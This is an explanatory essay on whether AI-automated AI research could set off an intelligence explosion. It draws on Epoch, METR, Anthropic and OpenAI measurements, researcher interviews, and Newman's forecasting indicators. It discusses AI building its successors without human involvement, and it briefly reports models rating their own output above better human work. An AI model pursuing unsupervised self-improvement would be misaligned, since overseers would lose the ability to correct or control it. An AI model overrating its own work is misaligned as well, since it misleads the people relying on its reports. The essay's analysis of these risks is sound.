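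Anson Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, examined both the bottleneck and the returns to research, r. Using the number of published papers to measure research, they got central estimates of r above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with wide uncertainty. They also used data from OpenAI, where research compute had grown at about 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at about 1.1. If compute counts for two thirds of research input and labour for one third, the input grew at about 1.15, and r is about 0.96.

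In a software intelligence explosion, only the labour would grow. At an elasticity of 1, Ho and Whitfill would therefore divide every estimate of r by three, which puts them all below 1. Davidson concludes that, at the same elasticity, the returns are "comfortably good enough" for an explosion. So the two sides disagree even in the middle case, where there is no ceiling. The division by three is unnecessary if better software reduces the compute needed for experiments at the same rate as it reduces the compute needed to run AI researchers, which again depends on whether small experiments are enough. Ho and Whitfill think that existing data cannot settle whether an explosion would happen, and propose giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets to see how much they discover.

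### What lab researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that had the same skills but worked 30 times as fast. This would provide 900 times as much research labour, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. The researchers first estimated how much faster one of their past projects would have gone, then how much faster the whole field would move. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times the normal pace.

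Most of them said the main limit was how long experiments take to run, and one said there was already a queue. They expected gains from better-designed experiments, fewer subtle mistakes and more small tests, since most of the time a small test takes is often spent coding it. But they disagreed about how far small tests could replace large ones. One pointed out that training a model on human ratings of its answers may do nothing for GPT-2, even though it works well on GPT-4. A lab that tested the method only on small models could have abandoned it.

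With equal weights, the formula converts their range into an elasticity between 0.5 and about 0.93. The lower part is well below Davidson's preferred values, and the upper part overlaps with them. The sample was only five people, found through the interviewers' own contacts, and the interviewers thought it best represented researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Even so, none of the estimates came close to a 900-fold speedup. The lowest was a doubling, which was the most Newman had expected from a smaller workforce.

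After weighing the bottleneck, Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion. This is not directly comparable to his earlier estimate of 65%, because he had changed the definition. In 2023 he had asked only whether progress would accelerate, and expected it to stop after a 100- to 1,000-fold gain. In 2025 he required at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware.

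### The time for one cycle

Ho and Whitfill also note that the usual model puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so suddenly adding a huge number of researchers would produce almost unlimited progress at once. In reality, researchers have to wait for an experiment to finish before they can use the result.

This waiting makes it hard to meet Ord's condition for a singularity, which is that the time for one trip round the loop must shrink towards zero. His August 2026 paper, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that it must also shrink quickly enough. If successive cycles take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total length grows without limit and there is no singularity. If each cycle takes half as long as the last, they all fit into a finite time, and even a fixed gain per cycle is enough for a singularity.

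Ord thinks it very unlikely that improvement cycles can become arbitrarily short. An AI might rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but developing a better way to train the model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing technology could take decades. The quickest cycles change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements early.

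Newman gave two reasons to expect slow hardware cycles. Replacing factory equipment takes time, and an improved chip design affects only the chips made afterwards, whereas a lab can immediately run an improved model on all its existing chips. Under Ord's result, a minimum cycle time also limits the software loop.

Progress could be dangerously fast even without an explosion. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. He also shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity, because a singularity depends on how returns and cycle times behave later. A reliable estimate of r today would therefore be useful evidence about whether an explosion starts, but much weaker evidence about where it ends.

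### Christiano's slow takeoff

In his 2018 post *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

This is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's forecast. World output now grows by about 3% a year, so it takes more than two decades to double. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, roughly twice the rate of China's economy during its boom. If a one-year doubling came immediately afterwards, the world economy would quadruple in five years.

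When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the post, they discussed a passage headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Christiano reasons that in a slow takeoff, AI systems weaker than a superintelligence are already transforming the economy, so the world changes sooner than it would if little happened until one system leapt ahead.

Newman's essay does not mention Christiano, so a comparison has to rest on what each of them wrote separately. Newman warns that AI might level off at a modestly superhuman level. Christiano's definition does not cover that case, because output might never double in a year. Also, if AI advances quickly inside a few companies but takes years to spread, as Newman thinks it might, and businesses then adopt it all at once, output could double in one year without doubling over four years first. That would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's definition, even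 though slow adoption caused it.

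## Reports from people who use AI to build AI

Economic models of the loop depend on how much AI speeds up research, which forecasters mostly had to guess for years. In 2025 and 2026, programmers and AI companies began to report the results of using AI to improve their own tools and models.

### Tools that improve the tools

In *Hyperproductivity*, Newman (2025) describes small teams of programmers who said their productivity was rising every week with no limit in sight. They left nearly all the direct work to AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, and spent their own time improving the agents' instructions and tools. Liu Xiaopai, a programmer in Beijing, ran one or two dozen products mostly alone and reported a profit of more than $1 million a year.

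The entrepreneur Jesse Vincent wrote down his working methods as "skills", sets of instructions for the AI model Claude. One of the first was a skill for writing skills. To add another, Claude makes up a task that the new skill should help with, then checks that it fails the task without the skill and succeeds with it. At Microsoft, a team under Sam Schillace, who founded Google Docs with Newman, used a toolkit called Amplifier to improve Amplifier itself.

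This resembles recursive self-improvement, because each new tool makes the next one easier to build. But people still chose what to improve, and the underlying model stayed the same. Better instructions bring out more of what a model can already do, so this kind of loop should stop producing gains until a lab releases a better model.

Newman had recently written that full automation of software engineering was years away. After hearing these reports, he wrote: "My confidence is shaken, but not yet broken." As far as he knew, the teams were all working on small, new projects, whereas most programmers extend large, old ones. They also picked tasks that suited their tools. And the teams' talent may have mattered more than their way of using AI. Small teams can do a lot, as Instagram did with only 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars.

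These are good reasons to distrust a handful of success stories, and nobody had measured how much more the teams produced. Newman said he would watch for the method to spread to large projects and to the leading labs, where he thought an intelligence explosion might first appear. The few reports he had from inside the labs suggested the method was not established there.

By mid-2026 AI agents were doing much of the labs' coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Newman's objection about small projects no longer holds, because this codebase is large and established.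 His objection about unusual people still applies, since lab staff know the models' strengths and weaknesses better than almost anyone.

### Four models of automation

The July 2025 workshop at Georgetown brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half of private discussion. Newman co-wrote the report, which records the group's findings rather than his own position. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off early. They often talked past one another because they imagined automation proceeding in different ways, which Toner and colleagues sorted into four models.

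| Model | What AI takes over | Pace of research | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | A growing share of the work, and finally all of it | 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive | Shrinks towards nothing |
| Fizzle | A growing share of the work | Levels off early, because further gains need too much research | Shrinks |
| Amdahl's law | Only certain kinds of work | Manageable, limited by the work that remains | Does what AI cannot |
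| Expanding pie | Existing tasks, while new ones keep appearing | Possibly very fast | Stays central |

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. For example, if AI never does more than 80% of the work, Newman's formula for partial automation gives at most a fivefold gain.

The workshop's main finding was that each camp can explain away evidence against its view. In 2025, models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, while an optimist could blame poor software tools and expect a sudden improvement once someone fixed them. When AI automates more tasks, an optimist expects this to help automate the rest, and a sceptic replies that AI automated the easy ones first.

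Anthropic's experience since then shows how hard it is to choose between the models. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts. The company then had Claude review every change too, and calculated that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That looks more like the explosion model, in which AI removes one bottleneck after another. Staff also took on projects nobody would have attempted before, which fits the expanding pie.

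Still, if AI took over more and more of the research for several years and progress did not speed up, that would be strong evidence against the explosion model.

### What Newman thought in April 2026

Newman said on Cognitive Revolution that he found it harder to deny that a takeoff was near, but still thought AI with the full range of human ability was some way off, though "quite a ways" might now mean only five years. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had just proved remarkably good at finding security flaws and working out how to exploit them. Newman gave that ability 300 points on an imaginary scale where the full human range is 50,000.

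He suspected that people overlook what AI lacks because they don't ask it to do things it can't do. But he struggled to give good examples, and said this made him worry that he was wrong.

A few weeks later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated at least a 60% chance that AI able to build its own successor without human involvement would exist by the end of 2028. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) said he had reached this conclusion reluctantly, from public information. His view is compatible with Newman's, since Clark was forecasting the automation of one field and Newman was talking about everything people can do.

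Newman's three open questions were what it takes to improve a model, whether skill at AI research carries over to softer fields, and whether that skill carries over to robotics. On the first, he wondered whether labs still depend on thousands of human experts and how much they learn from watching customers use their models. The labs have since published a partial answer but withheld the most useful details.

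The other two remain largely open. Anthropic expects AI that can automate its own research to have skills that transfer to the rest of science, and thinks robotics might quickly follow. Reed expects a shortage of data to prevent that rapid spread. Neither has direct evidence, because no such system exists yet. Newman warned against judging robots by videos, since a robot that performs a scripted action once may still be unable to do a messy job repeatedly.

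### Progress compared with spending

In his 2023 essay, Newman, posting as snewman, named four things to watch for signs of a takeoff. The most important was how fast AI improves compared with spending on research. Progress that continued only because spending grew exponentially would be evidence against a takeoff, since spending has to level off eventually.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from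 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. On the central estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. In 2023 Newman expected self-improvement to have a minimal effect in the near term, and thought that even human-level AI researchers would at most double the pace. The first expectation no longer holds, and the second now looks doubtful because Anthropic has come close to doubling its pace with AI that still needs people to direct it.

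The estimate has serious weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could help competitors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Lorica also reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up and saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year.

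Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version of the same report that it had passed that mark, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. A separate review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

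Spending has also accelerated. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that combined revenue at the leading companies, which helps pay for chips, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of eight times so far in 2026. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation for faster progress, but experiments and coding agents also need chips. Newman's first sign is therefore evidence of faster progress, but not yet of a loop that would continue if spending levelled off.

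Part of the acceleration may also be temporary. The length of software tasks that models can complete has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*. According to the essay, growth should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets, because labs can't keep increasing that share quickly.

### What code and staff surveys can't show

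Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Lines of code measure quantity, and when code takes less effort to write, people also write it for jobs that were not worth doing before. Writing code is also only one part of research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has similar problems. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company's supply of chips had also grown. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model for security reasons that month, its use of chips for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers used about 85% of the freed capacity for work on other models. If spare chips fill up within a week, many experiments are probably waiting for them.

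Staff impressions are also hard to interpret. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research employees to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would produce without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to judge such gains.

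Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on the strongest reading, a fourfold productivity gain would make AI as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Its author considers this very unlikely. Even if it were true, progress might not be four times as fast. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 and equal weights for labour and compute, four times the labour on the same chips only doubles the pace.

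### How much of the research AI does

Second, Newman wanted to watch the level of work that AI does. In 2023 he thought it did only routine coding and some data preparation. Toner and colleagues later described four levels, from lowest to highest: software engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting a research strategy.

AI has quickly climbed the lower part of this ladder. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The company warns that the result is weak evidence of how much real training would speed up, because it depends on how much the starting code can be improved.

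Anthropic also asked a group of agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the strong model's results when supervised by the weak model and its results when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

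The models' judgment has improved less. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, and had several models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Such a model could offer useful second opinions, but a lab would do much worse if it let the model make the decisions.

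OpenAI reports similar figures. It says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays for each human workday. But high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

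### Human data and running costs

Newman's third sign was dependence on human data. He wrote in 2023 that self-improvement would "never have a large impact" until AI no longer needed such data. Labs now depend on it less. According to Toner and colleagues, they use AI on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers, which used to require human judgment. But labs still buy examples from human experts, and AI has sped up research anyway. If a near doubling of progress counts as a large impact, Newman's prediction was wrong.

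The fourth sign was the cost of running AI, because self-improvement works best if AI is much cheaper than human researchers. OpenAI's median researcher used almost no AI agents in February 2026, but by August used more than $600 worth a day at the prices customers pay. Willison (2026) guesses that the steepest rise came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Over a year of 250 working days, $600 a day is $150,000. The heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000 worth a day, or more than $1.75 million a year.

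These bills are large because researchers use so much AI, but an hour of its work can still be cheap. Anthropic's agents used about $18,000 of computing on the supervision problem, or roughly $22 an hour. Low running costs help the loop for now, but prices could rise as AI improves. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Clark quotes, argues that AI is cheap partly because it can't yet do much of what top people can. Once it can, he thinks a chip could rent for $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price.

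### Mathematical insight and research judgment

Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (January 2025) described the slowest and fastest paths to AGI that he could defend. By AGI he meant AI that could replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity. He thought the most important sign would be AI speeding up AI research, but doubted that outsiders could see it. METR's redacted report supports that doubt.

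Newman also listed signs the public could observe, such as agents working reliably, completing long tasks and succeeding at work without clear answers. On the slow path, pundits would still be waiting for useful agents after 2030, and AI would only double the speed of researchers looking for new ideas. In software, useful agents have arrived much sooner. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, well beyond the "multiple hours" Newman had asked for.

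His slow path also assumed that AI would struggle with problems that take people more than a few hours, because choosing among many possible steps requires a kind of taste that nobody knew how to train. AI has since helped solve much longer problems in mathematics. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In November, a start-up's research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing on the third day of a run. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared the same month. Experts had worked on the first two problems for years or decades and on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so AI can find ideas that people have missed.

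A famous conjecture, however, comes with a fixed goal, and a computer can check the proof. Newman's fast path included an awkward period in which AI far surpasses people at self-contained problems in mathematics and coding but remains limited at tasks such as setting a research agenda. That describes late 2026 well. Even on this path, he found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without several lucky breakthroughs, such as AI that keeps learning on the job.

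Epoch AI tested the other kind of work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Newman could not think of examples like these in April.

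GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index, but Astra scored 17 points lower on the test's real tasks. For its estimate, METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of that index, so a doubling in the rate of benchmark progress may not mean research judgment is improving twice as fast.
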